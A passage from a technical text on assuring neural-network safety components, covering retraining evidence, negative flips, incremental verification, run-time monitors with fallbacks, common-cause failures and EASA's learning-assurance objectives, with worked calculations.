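Two research groups built tools for this kind of analysis in 2022. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, studied a factory vehicle that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They expressed evidence and assumptions as formulas or measurements with searchable tags. One formula assumes that any vehicle behind keeps its braking distance, so a false alarm cannot cause a rear-end collision. If the factory buys trucks that take longer to stop, engineers can search for "braking distance", find this assumption and check whether it still holds. If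 all the evidence remains valid, they only need to update the stored values. Otherwise they try to restore the evidence, for example by collecting more data, and restructure the argument only if that fails.

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) focuses on arguments that the data are sufficient. It presents a tool that, when the network's possible inputs change, identifies the affected datasets and performance requirements and recommends what to do. The tool was demonstrated on a pedestrian detector.

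Both tools are most useful when the surroundings or the data requirements change. They help less when the weights change, because a search for evidence that depends on the weights returns every test result and proof. The methods described below are meant to make that evidence easier to replace.

### Sorting the evidence

If version 4.3 has the same task, layers and operational design domain as version 4.2, the engineers can usually sort the evidence like this:

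| Evidence | After retraining | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Keep | They describe the car and the road, unless the update adds a new function |
| Design of monitors that don't use the network's signals | Keep | Limits based on the network's signals need new measurements |
| Checks of the old images and labels | Keep | New images need their own checks |
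| Accuracy, fog and other behaviour tests | Repeat | The results describe the old parameters |
| Comparison of trained and deployed models | Repeat | Rounding affects the new weights differently |
| Share of dangerous bit flips | Repeat | It depends on the parameters |
| Response time on the car's computer | Reuse conditionally | The layers, number formats, compiler and later processing steps must be the same |
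| Verification images | Reuse conditionally | The developers must not have used them to improve or choose the new version |
| Formal proofs | Reuse as a starting point | The weights must have changed only slightly |
| Operating hours | Reuse conditionally | A separate argument must show that the new network is no worse |

### Negative flips

Suppose the engineers run both versions on the same 10,000 test images, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

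| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 300 corrected mistakes to 200 new ones would occur in only about one test in 100,000. But those 200 new mistakes are half of the new version's 400. They are negative flips, mistakes on images that the old version classified correctly. The number of negative flips can't be worked out from the accuracy scores, which are compatible with any number from 0 to 400.

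The 200 flips matter more to the safety case than the net gain of 100 images because they contradict evidence that the case already relies on. The rest of the car may also compensate for the old network's mistakes but not for the new network's. For example, if the makers updated the car's map to include the signs that version 4.2 missed, the map won't help with the signs that only version 4.3 misses.

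The flips can make the new version worse on the road. Suppose 1,000 of the test images show signs at night and include 150 of the negative flips, while all 300 corrections are in daylight. The error rate then falls by 2.8 percentage points in daylight but rises by 15 points at night. If more than about 16% of the signs cars encounter are at night, version 4.3 makes more mistakes than version 4.2.

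The engineers should therefore sort the flips by driving condition and by the hazard they could cause, and set a limit on dangerous flips. They need about 3,000 signs without a dangerous flip to show with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule, that the rate of dangerous flips is below one in 1,000.

Several training methods can reduce negative flips. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, survey methods that researchers developed to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. Engineers can mix old images into the new training data, freeze some weights, or penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. In another method, called distillation, they penalise the new network for departing from the old one's scores:

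total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference between the old and new scores)

The engineers can target negative flips by applying the penalty only to images that the old network classified correctly. A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but may prevent some of the 300 corrections. None of these methods guarantees that the network will keep its old abilities, so the engineers still have to count the flips.

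### Reusing proofs

A verifier can often prove a property of a slightly changed network faster by splitting the problem the same way it did in the earlier proof. The small network in the section on formal verification had the output y = max(0, 2x) − max(0, x) + 0.3, and the verifier proved that y is positive by splitting the problem at x = 0. If retraining changes the 2 to 2.1, the same split still works, so the verifier can skip its failed attempt on the whole range and check the two halves directly. It calculates new bounds for the new weights, so the proof is valid for the retrained network.

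Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN on this idea. It also drops splits that helped little the first time and tries the useful ones earlier. Its average speed-up was 2.4 times for image networks and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The benefit depended heavily on how much the weights had changed:

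| Change to the weights | Speed-up across five image networks |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 times |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 times |
| Random changes of 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

A figure below 1 means IVAN was slower than starting again. With 10% changes, this happened for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

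For changes to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues calculate how far the weights can move before the old splits might stop working:

largest safe change = smallest proved margin ÷ (√2 × largest signal norm)

The √2 applies when the property compares two scores. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Suppose the hand detector's smallest proved margin is 0.5 and none of its 100 middle units exceeds 1, so the signal norm is at most 10. The old splits are guaranteed to work for changes of up to 0.035. Rounding the 200 last-layer weights to 8 bits could cause a change of up to 0.055, so the engineers would have to measure the actual change before relying on the guarantee.

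In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Olive, a tool that first checks the parts of the old proof where a failure seems most likely. They tested it on 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or quantised networks. On average, its balanced version was 1.7 to 7.3 times as fast as an ordinary verifier for 13 of the networks, and 15 and 36 times as fast for the other two. Most of its advantage over IVAN came from finding counterexamples sooner. When the property was true, the two tools took about the same time because both had to check every part of the proof.

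These speed-ups come mainly from rounded, pruned or randomly altered networks. A network retrained from a different seed may use its units in completely different ways, which could make the old splits useless.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work in the opposite order. Before the update, they calculate a range for each weight such that the network performs as required with any combination of weights within the ranges. If training moves a weight outside its range, a program returns it to the nearest permitted value. For example, the neuron in the section on formal verification, with weights 0.5 and −0.2, keeps a non-negative output if neither weight moves by more than 0.06. If training changes the 0.5 to 0.6, the program sets it to 0.56.

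The guarantee holds whatever the new training data contain, but it does not ensure that the network learns the new task well. In the experiments, it covered only average accuracy on the old task, so the network's classification of individual images could still change. A certificate based on test images also needs a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence, the margin is 1.9 percentage points if the engineers did not use those images to choose the ranges.

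The bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network for digits and the larger ResNet-18 for photographs, but they retrained only ResNet-18's last layer after the first task. A car maker could use the method more easily to make small adjustments to a detector's last layer than to retrain the whole detector.

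### Reusing operating hours

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* that IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL scheme, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too strict because a good record for a slightly different version is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much that record should count.

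Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that version 4.2 met its target and 90% sure that version 4.3 is no worse. If both statements are true, version 4.3 meets the target. There is a 5% chance that the first is false and a 10% chance that the second is. In the worst case these chances don't overlap, so the guaranteed confidence is

95% + 90% − 100% = 85%

The true confidence may be higher, but these two beliefs alone cannot guarantee more. The guaranteed confidence also falls with each update. If the engineers compare each new version only with the one before and are 90% sure each time, it is 75% after two updates and 65% after three.

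More failure-free driving with version 4.2 could raise the 95% almost to 100%, and the guarantee almost to 90%, but it can also change how sure the engineers should be that version 4.3 is no worse. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a case in which a longer good record for the old system eventually reduces confidence in the new one. Being 90% sure that the new system is no worse leaves a 10% chance that it is worse, and that chance may depend on how good the old system is. In the most pessimistic case, the new system is worse exactly when the old one is extremely good, and a long failure-free record makes it more likely that the old one is extremely good. In one of the paper's calculations, confidence in the new system started to fall after about 500 million failure-free uses of the old one.

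This can't happen if the engineers can justify being 90% sure *whatever the old system's true failure rate is*. Even an endless failure-free record for the old system guarantees only 90% confidence in the new one. Any further confidence has to come from testing the new system, as in the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier.

This stronger belief is easiest to justify when engineers keep the old system and add an independent protection, because the combination should fail only where the old system failed. A retrained network with 200 negative flips doesn't meet this condition. The makers could come closer to meeting it by running both detectors and stopping the car if either reports a stop sign. The pair would miss only signs that version 4.2 also misses. But their false reports can add up, so if each detector meets SR2's limit of 1%, their combined false-report rate could still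 approach 2%.

The makers can also gather new evidence gradually. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a new system's use in steps, using safe operation at each step as evidence for the next. If 100 cars each drive version 4.3 for 30 hours without a dangerous failure, the makers can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous failures is at most one per 1,000 hours before they send the update to more cars.

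### Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a medical device maker get future changes approved together with the device. In the United States, Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker then needs no new application to release an update that follows the plan, but normally needs one for a significant change outside it. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020.

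The maker of the eye-disease detector discussed earlier could write a plan for adding a second type of camera. The plan might fix the network's layers and the source of the new images, and require a minimum accuracy for each camera on images the developers have not seen. It should also limit negative flips among patients with severe disease, because higher average accuracy could hide new misses in that group. If an update fails any of these tests, the maker keeps the old version.

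The FDA approves the tests and limits in an update plan before the new network exists, so each update still needs its own test results. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using their certified ranges as evidence for such plans, since the ranges apply before anyone has chosen the new weights.

### Learning in service

A car could also keep training its detector while it drives, to adapt to local signs or an ageing camera without waiting for a release. But every training step creates a network that nobody has tested. The car lacks reliable labels, and if the detector trains on its own outputs, it may learn to repeat its mistakes. A month of motorway driving could also make it worse at recognising stop signs.

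Separate learning also makes the fleet's experience much less useful as evidence. If 10,000 cars run the same parameter file for 400 hours each without a dangerous failure, the combined 4 million hours support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 1.3 million hours. If every car has its own network, each network has only 400 hours of driving, which supports a limit of about one failure in 133 hours.

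EASA's current guidance excludes learning in service. Carmakers can get much of the benefit of such learning by collecting difficult images from their cars, labelling them, retraining a single network at the factory, and releasing it as a new frozen version with its own evidence.

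## Monitors, redundancy and fallback around the network

Retraining a network means redoing much of the evidence in its safety case, because that evidence describes one set of parameters. Engineers can avoid much of this work if a simpler element, which they can assure by conventional methods, enforces safety. In the cutting machine, they could put a light curtain, a row of light beams with a sensor for each, between the operator and the blade. The blade stops when a hand breaks a beam. The network monitors a wider area and flashes a warning lamp when a hand comes near, so that operators rarely trip the curtain. If a retrained network performs worse, the blade stops more often and the factory loses production, but the operator keeps the same protection.

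### The pattern and its claims

Agogino and colleagues describe an arrangement with four parts. A complex controller, made up of the network and the software that acts on its outputs, normally runs the system. A monitor checks for danger. A simple fallback, such as a braking routine, can bring the system to a safe state. A switch hands control to the fallback when the monitor raises an alarm. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants commonly use such monitors, because they limit how much of the system must be highly trusted.

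The safety case then needs four claims about the parts around the network. For an aircraft that a network steers along a runway, they might look like this:

| Claim | For the aircraft | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the hazard | It raises an alarm whenever the aircraft is heading off the runway | The satellite position is less accurate than the engineers assumed |
| The system acts in time | The aircraft stops before the edge | A wet surface lengthens the stopping distance |
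| The fallback reaches a safe state | A stationary aircraft is safe | Another aircraft is about to land |
| The monitor and fallback don't fail together with the network | Whatever misleads the network leaves them working | Low sun blinds a camera that both the network and the monitor use |

Engineers can check the claim about time by calculating how far from the edge the monitor must raise the alarm. Suppose the aircraft rolls at 10 metres per second, the network steers it 10 degrees off course, the monitor and switch take half a second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 3 metres per second squared. The aircraft travels 5 metres before braking and 16.7 metres while braking, so it moves 21.7 × sin 10° = 3.8 metres sideways. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm while the aircraft is still at least 3.8 metres from the edge. At 5 metres per second, 1.2 metres is enough.

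The claim about a safe state is harder to support for other vehicles. A car that stops without warning on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. When the fallback is risky, false alarms that trigger it add to the danger.

The pattern helps because the modest failure rates of the network and the monitor multiply. If the network would steer the aircraft off the runway in one taxi run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the aircraft leaves the runway about once in a million runs. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 clean runs support the first figure and 3,000 errors caught without a miss support the second, each with 95% confidence. Showing the combined rate by testing the whole system would take three million clean runs. But the monitor's miss rate has to hold in the situations where the network fails, and those may also be the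 hardest for the monitor.

If the monitor takes no signal from the network, and conventional code limits how sharply the network can steer, the first three claims still hold after the network is retrained. But the makers have to check how often the new network fails. If it fails in one run in 100, the aircraft leaves the runway ten times as often as before, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

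### Trust in the guard or trust in the network

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that safety cases should rest on such guards and place as little trust as possible in the learned element. They argue that testing alone is not enough for assurance, because engineers also need to know how a component works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires, which they can know about conventional software but not about a network. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and want several layers of defence around it, so that no single failure can cause an accident. They call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to safe AI.

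Perception is the difficulty, because a guard meant to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian must detect the pedestrian, which is the task engineers use the network for. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the guard may itself need AI. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they describe an autonomous vehicle as acting on a model of its surroundings built by learned perception, and say that nobody can assure the model's accuracy. If the guard uses the same model, even flawless braking code will not stop the car from hitting a pedestrian who is missing from that model. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, likewise asks in the presentation *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

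When a guard itself needs AI, Bloomfield and Rushby call for it to differ from the main network and be demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating this requires a long failure-free test of the guard, repeated each time engineers retrain it, which brings back the problem that guards were meant to avoid.

The strength of the argument for guards therefore depends on the hazard. It is strong where a simple sensor measures the dangerous quantity directly, as when a light curtain detects a hand or satellite navigation gives the distance to the runway edge. Radar is an intermediate case because it can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, but may also report a harmless metal plate in the road. Missing a stop sign is dangerous because of what the sign means, which no simple sensor can measure. A map offers an independent check, but it won't show a temporary sign put up that morning. For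 such a sign, the safety argument still has to include the network and all the evidence about its parameters that this requires.

### What a monitor can check

The simplest **input-domain check** tests whether the system is inside its operational design domain. Agogino and colleagues give the rule that an aircraft may steer itself only between 9:00 and 14:30. Their taxiing network was trained on images taken at 9:00, and its success rate in simulation fell dramatically after about 14:00, when the light and shadows were different. A time check is easy to assure, but it can't detect unusual shadows during the permitted hours.

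An out-of-domain detector checks whether the image itself is unlike the training images. One common design passes the image through part of a network to get a short list of numbers, then measures how far this list is from the lists for the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms.

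Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 98% of its alarms are false. At 10 images a second, it raises an alarm about every two seconds. R2U2, a monitoring tool that Agogino and colleagues describe, lets engineers specify how often or for how long a fault must appear before the system switches to the fallback. Waiting removes brief false alarms, but it uses up time that the fallback may need.

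A network can also be wrong about a familiar image or right about an unfamiliar one. If 60 of its 100 mistakes occur on familiar images, even a perfect out-of-domain detector can catch only the other 40.

**Uncertainty estimates** address wrong answers more directly. The monitor can raise an alarm when the network's decision margin is small, or when several networks trained for the same task disagree. Neither method catches a mistake that every network makes with high confidence, and the 50 medical networks described earlier all got some images wrong in the same way.

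Plausibility checks compare the network's output with what is physically possible. If a network places an aircraft 3 metres left of the centreline and, a tenth of a second later, 3 metres right of it, the aircraft must have moved sideways at 60 metres per second for both positions to be correct. Agogino and colleagues include a similar rule that outputs should not fluctuate, and another that an aircraft near the right edge must not keep moving right. A check on fluctuation can miss an error that grows slowly and smoothly.

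Cross-checks between sensors can catch such an error if its cause doesn't also affect the second sensor. Retraining also disturbs these checks the least. Range limits and monitors that use the network's scores or internal signals need new measurements after each retraining. A checksum has a narrower purpose than any of these monitors, because it only checks that the weights are intact, and intact weights can still give a wrong answer.

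### When both channels fail together

Suppose two channels, such as two detectors, each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both. With p for each channel's failure probability and β for the common share,

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

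The first term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and the second adds less than 0.000001. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 20,000 demands, 50 times as often as the independent calculation gives. Halving each channel's failure rate roughly halves the joint rate, whereas it would quarter the joint rate if the channels failed independently.

Two networks can fail together without any shared part. Suppose 1% of images are hard, each network fails on one in ten of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each network then fails once in 1,000 images. Even if their failures on the hard images are completely independent of each other, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all images, or one in 10,000. The reason is that a failure by one network makes it more likely that the image is hard. In general,

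probability that both fail = p² + variance of the difficulty

where an image's difficulty is the probability that a network trained this way gets it wrong. The variance is zero only if every image is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true of photographs.

Experiments support this concern. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that networks performing the same vision task made correlated errors, in at least some cases. The errors stayed correlated even when the networks had separate training data, designs and training, and when the researchers used special loss functions to make them fail independently. They studied this because carmakers often turn to redundancy when they can't collect enough labelled data to show directly that a car drives better than a person.

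A different seed or supplier is weak evidence that two networks will fail independently. A different kind of sensor is better evidence, since low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, though a power failure can still disable both. Engineers can't easily measure the remaining correlation. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together at most once in a million demands, they need three million demands without a joint failure, as many as they would need for a single channel with the same target.

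### A taxiing aircraft with run-time assurance

Several teams have built monitors for the taxiing task as part of a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a version in which a camera on the wing of an unmanned aircraft feeds a network of about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller uses both estimates to steer. The safety requirement is to stay on the runway. To leave room for correction, the aircraft should also stay within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit based on advice from professional pilots.

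The monitor estimates the probability that the aircraft is really within this limit:

1. It divides the possible true positions across the runway into nine bands.
2. A set of 280 decision trees examines the camera image and gives a probability for each band. A separate detector flags unusual images, which the monitor then treats as poor evidence of position.
3. The monitor combines these probabilities with the previous position and the network's previous estimates, because those estimates determined how the controller steered.
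4. It adds up the probability outside the 2-metre limit. If this reaches 30%, the claim that the aircraft is within the limit no longer holds.
5. It also forecasts the position over the next two seconds, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

The system uses the result to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose the 30% threshold with their industrial partners, using engineering judgement to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

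The monitor was tested in a flight simulator with two versions of the network. In the table, "detected" is the share of real violations of the 2-metre limit that were recognised, and "false alarms" is the share of safe positions reported as violations. The network's own result comes from checking whether its distance estimate exceeds 2 metres.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Network: detected / false alarms | Monitor: detected / false alarms |
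|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 15% | 100% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 17% | 100% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 13% | 100% / 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 0% | 99% / 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 0% | 80% / 2% |

The monitor helped most where the network performed worst. Under cloud at 12:15, the network failed to recognise 99% of the violations and the monitor detected nearly all of them. But the monitor also raised false alarms for one safe position in five, which would make the aircraft stop constantly if every alarm triggered the brakes. At 11:45, the monitor missed a fifth of the violations. The perfect scores don't prove that the miss rate is zero, because even detecting all of 1,000 independent violations would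 support only an upper limit of 0.3%.

Independence from the network is the weakest part of a safety case built on this monitor. The monitor's decision trees were trained on about 37,000 simulated images, and it uses the same camera as the network. It also uses the network's estimates, so engineers would have to refit and retest it after retraining the network.

Cofer's team built a more independent design for the same task, with three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline. One uses satellite navigation, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up acceleration measurements. The system continually selects the monitor with the highest confidence. The acceleration monitor can substitute for the others only temporarily because its small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position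 error of 2 metres after 20 seconds. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after slowing or stopping.

The system chooses among three recovery actions, NORMAL, SLOW and HALT, using the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The team generated the code that selects monitors and actions from formal specifications, along with a proof that it is correct. In one demonstration at 16:00, they deliberately used a network trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The design works because satellite navigation and a runway map give the aircraft's position without a network, although they wouldn't reveal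 a vehicle parked on the runway.

### Indicators in service

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes monitors as a form of run-time certification, which shifts part of the assurance work from development to operation. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) show how records from service could feed back into the safety case for the taxiing aircraft. They model an accident as a chain of events with barriers, such as a monitor or emergency brakes, that can interrupt it. They assign each event and barrier an expected failure rate. An indicator then compares a count from operation over a stated period with a limit.

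Suppose the monitor failed to take over from the network in 10 of 200 test demands, or 5%. Over the next 40 demands, the engineers expect 40 × 5% = 2 failures. If they see no more than two, they keep the estimate. If they see six, they raise it to (10 + 6) ÷ (200 + 40) = 6.7% and recalculate the probability of an accident, which rises by a third if nothing else has changed. Chance can also trigger such a simple indicator, since a monitor whose true failure rate is still 5% would fail three or more times in about a third of such periods.

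The response depends on the target for accidents:

- If the accident probability has risen but remains below the target, the engineers improve the weak barrier or accept the higher risk.
- If it has risen above the target, the operator stops using the system while the engineers reassess the risk and add protection or redesign it.
- If every known cause and barrier performs as expected but the accident probability still rises, the design is incomplete, or unsafe if the probability exceeds the target.

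Barrier failures are much more common than accidents, so counting them reveals a weakening monitor earlier. Engineers must keep the original definition of a failure. If an operator delays the monitor's alarm to reduce stops and no longer counts late alarms as failures, the indicator will improve while the risk grows.

Denney and colleagues also link the indicators to the claims in the safety case and colour each claim green, orange or red as data arrive. A claim that depends on several others turns green only if all of them are green. The colours show whether the measurements are within their limits, but they can't reveal a hazard that no indicator covers. The risk model also doesn't yet include dependencies between barriers, which they list as an extension. This is a serious gap, because standing water can both hide the centreline from the network and lengthen the braking distance, and a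 model that treats the two failures as independent will underestimate the risk.

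## What the standards require

When engineers need someone else's approval, laws and standards determine part of the evidence they have to show. A law binds everyone in its territory, but a published standard binds a maker only if a law, an authority or a contract refers to it. Even when a well-known standard isn't binding, a maker who departs from it will usually have to explain why. Drafts are not binding and may still change. Laws mostly set goals, so the detailed requirements for neural networks are in standards, guidance and drafts.

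The broadest of the laws is the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, report that amendments in May 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, took machinery and its AI safety components out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the separate Machinery Regulation. Until then, makers can follow the standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. The makers of the hand detector must still make the cutting machine safe under general machinery law, but for now the AI Act's high-risk rules don't directly specify what they must show about the network.

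Aviation has more detailed documents, but few of them are binding. EASA (2026) lists three of its own: Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI (March 2024), the proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 (November 2025), and a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper (June 2026). The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are jointly writing an industry standard, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983.

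| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI in general | Law since August 2024, applied in phases |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars that keep their lane without the driver | Binding in countries that apply it |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Published standard |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Vehicle functions that perform too poorly without any fault | Published standard |
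| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous products | Published standard |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety functions in any industry | Published standard, being revised |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Published specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety | Published report without requirements |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning in aviation | Published guidance |
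| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | The same, with more techniques and more automation | Proposal; comments closed in August |
| NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed rules; comments closed in March |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft, due on 31 December |

### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation authorities have traditionally relied on engineers tracing each line of code to a requirement. For neural networks, EASA replaces this with learning assurance, a planned set of activities meant to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the process as a W made of two Vs. The first V runs from the data requirements through training to tests of the trained model. The second covers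 turning that model into software or hardware and testing it again.

Guidance can become binding on a particular project. Until the rules are final, EASA uses the Concept Paper's objectives to write special conditions for each application, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The objectives most relevant to parameter change carry these numbers in EASA's Issue 02:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | What varies |
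|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give a numerical bound on the gap between measured and true error | Inputs |
| LM-06 | Record any pruning, quantisation or similar change after training, and assess its effect | Parameters, through optimisation |
| LM-07 | Give evidence that the training process is reproducible | Parameters, through retraining |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Parameters, through changed data, labels, starting weights or settings |
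| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise | Inputs |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Inputs |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion step and validate its effect | Parameters and arithmetic |

EASA's "stability" therefore means training repeatability in LM-11 and input robustness in LM-12. No learning or implementation objective in Issue 02 requires the applicant to measure the third property, parameter sensitivity, which is how far the outputs move when a stored weight changes. EASA leaves the hardware to separate guidance, which exists for conventional chips but has not yet been written for graphics processors and other AI accelerators. But the damage from a flipped bit depends on the trained weights, which hardware engineers may treat as ordinary data. An applicant could meet every objective in the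 table without measuring what share of bit flips are dangerous, unless the safety assessment of the whole system requires it.

#### Reproducible training

For LM-07, EASA suggests estimating the bias and variance of the chosen type of network on the validation images. Bias is the error that remains on average because the network is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the result depends on the particular training data. Applicants can estimate variance by training repeatedly on different parts or random resamples of the data. EASA recommends a network complex enough to keep bias low without making variance high.

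Evidence of reproducibility can look good even when the training process is not repeatable in ways that matter. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained had nearly equal scores on ordinary tests, which an applicant could present as excellent reproducibility, but their scores on pixelated images varied widely. LM-11 is better suited to catching this problem because it covers random starting weights as well as labelling errors and noise in the training data. However, the applicant still chooses how to measure the effect, so the networks from repeated training runs should also go through the stress tests.

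A related objective, LM-08, requires the selected model's estimated bias and variance to meet the applicant's own limits. EASA suggests measuring variance as the statistical variance of the training error. If an applicant calculates this over the images for a single network, the result says nothing about repeatability. Suppose each correct answer scores 0, each mistake scores 1 and the network is wrong on a share e of the images. The variance is then

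e × (1 − e)

If a network has an error rate of 1% and each output is scored as right or wrong, the variance across test inputs is always 0.0099, regardless of how a network trained from another seed would perform. To support a claim about retraining, the applicant has to calculate the variance across several trained networks.

#### Coverage and bounds

LM-12 and LM-13 apply across the whole operational design domain, including rare combinations of conditions. For LM-13, EASA also includes images from outside the domain and adversarial inputs. It considers formal methods promising but notes that they can evaluate only small regions around particular inputs.

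Under LM-16, the applicant then confirms that the performance tests covered every pair of ODD parameters. The stop-sign detector faces six conditions, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign. Three have four settings each and three have three, which gives 1,728 full combinations but only 183 pairs of settings. About 20 well-chosen images could cover every pair, but measuring performance takes far more. To show that the detector misses at most one sign in 200 for every pairing of fog and rain, the engineers need 598 successes in each of 16 pairings, or 9,568 signs. A failure that occurs only with fog, glare and a half-hidden sign together could still go undetected, because the tests don't have to cover every combination of three settings.

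The bound required by LM-04 is usually too large to be useful if it is based on the network's flexibility, so an applicant may calculate it from the test results instead. LM-14 then requires the applicant to verify the bound using the test set. If both steps use the same images, the check can't fail and adds no evidence.

#### Conversion and retraining

LM-06 applies to pruning, quantisation and other optimisations that change the model's behaviour. The applicant may leave harmless optimisations until implementation. EASA gives the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, and Winograd convolution as examples, but neither is reliably harmless. Jia and Rinard found misclassified images inside a verified region most often with the Winograd implementation. An 8-bit integer version of ResNet-50, which uses arithmetic close to fixed-point, gave different answers on about 320 of Rane's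 7,854 images.

In practice, the tolerance determines whether an optimisation counts as harmless, and the applicant sets it as one of the requirements under IMP-01. Suppose one car maker allows conversion to change a sign's confidence score by 0.001 and another allows 0.05. Both can satisfy IMP-04, but for the second maker any box that scored between 0.55 and 0.65 may cross the 0.6 threshold. Later objectives reduce this risk by requiring applicants to verify that conversion has not damaged the properties they wanted to preserve (IMP-06), assess the differences between the training and target platforms (IMP-07), and run the converted model on the test set (IMP-08).

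When engineers adapt an existing network to a new or related task by training it further, EASA applies objectives LM-01 to LM-15 and implementation objectives IMP-01 to IMP-11 again, even if the early layers are frozen. For networks bought from a supplier, the applicant may use the supplier's documents for some objectives, including LM-11, if the documents are good enough. RU-03 also requires the applicant to deactivate any functions that the system doesn't use. If a detector was trained on 80 kinds of object and the system needs only one, engineers can suppress the other 79 output scores, but they can't remove the weights behind them, because the remaining score uses those weights too.

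Because EASA excludes learning in service, the guidance for LM-02 requires the applicant to confirm that the system has no capability for it.

### From guidance to rules

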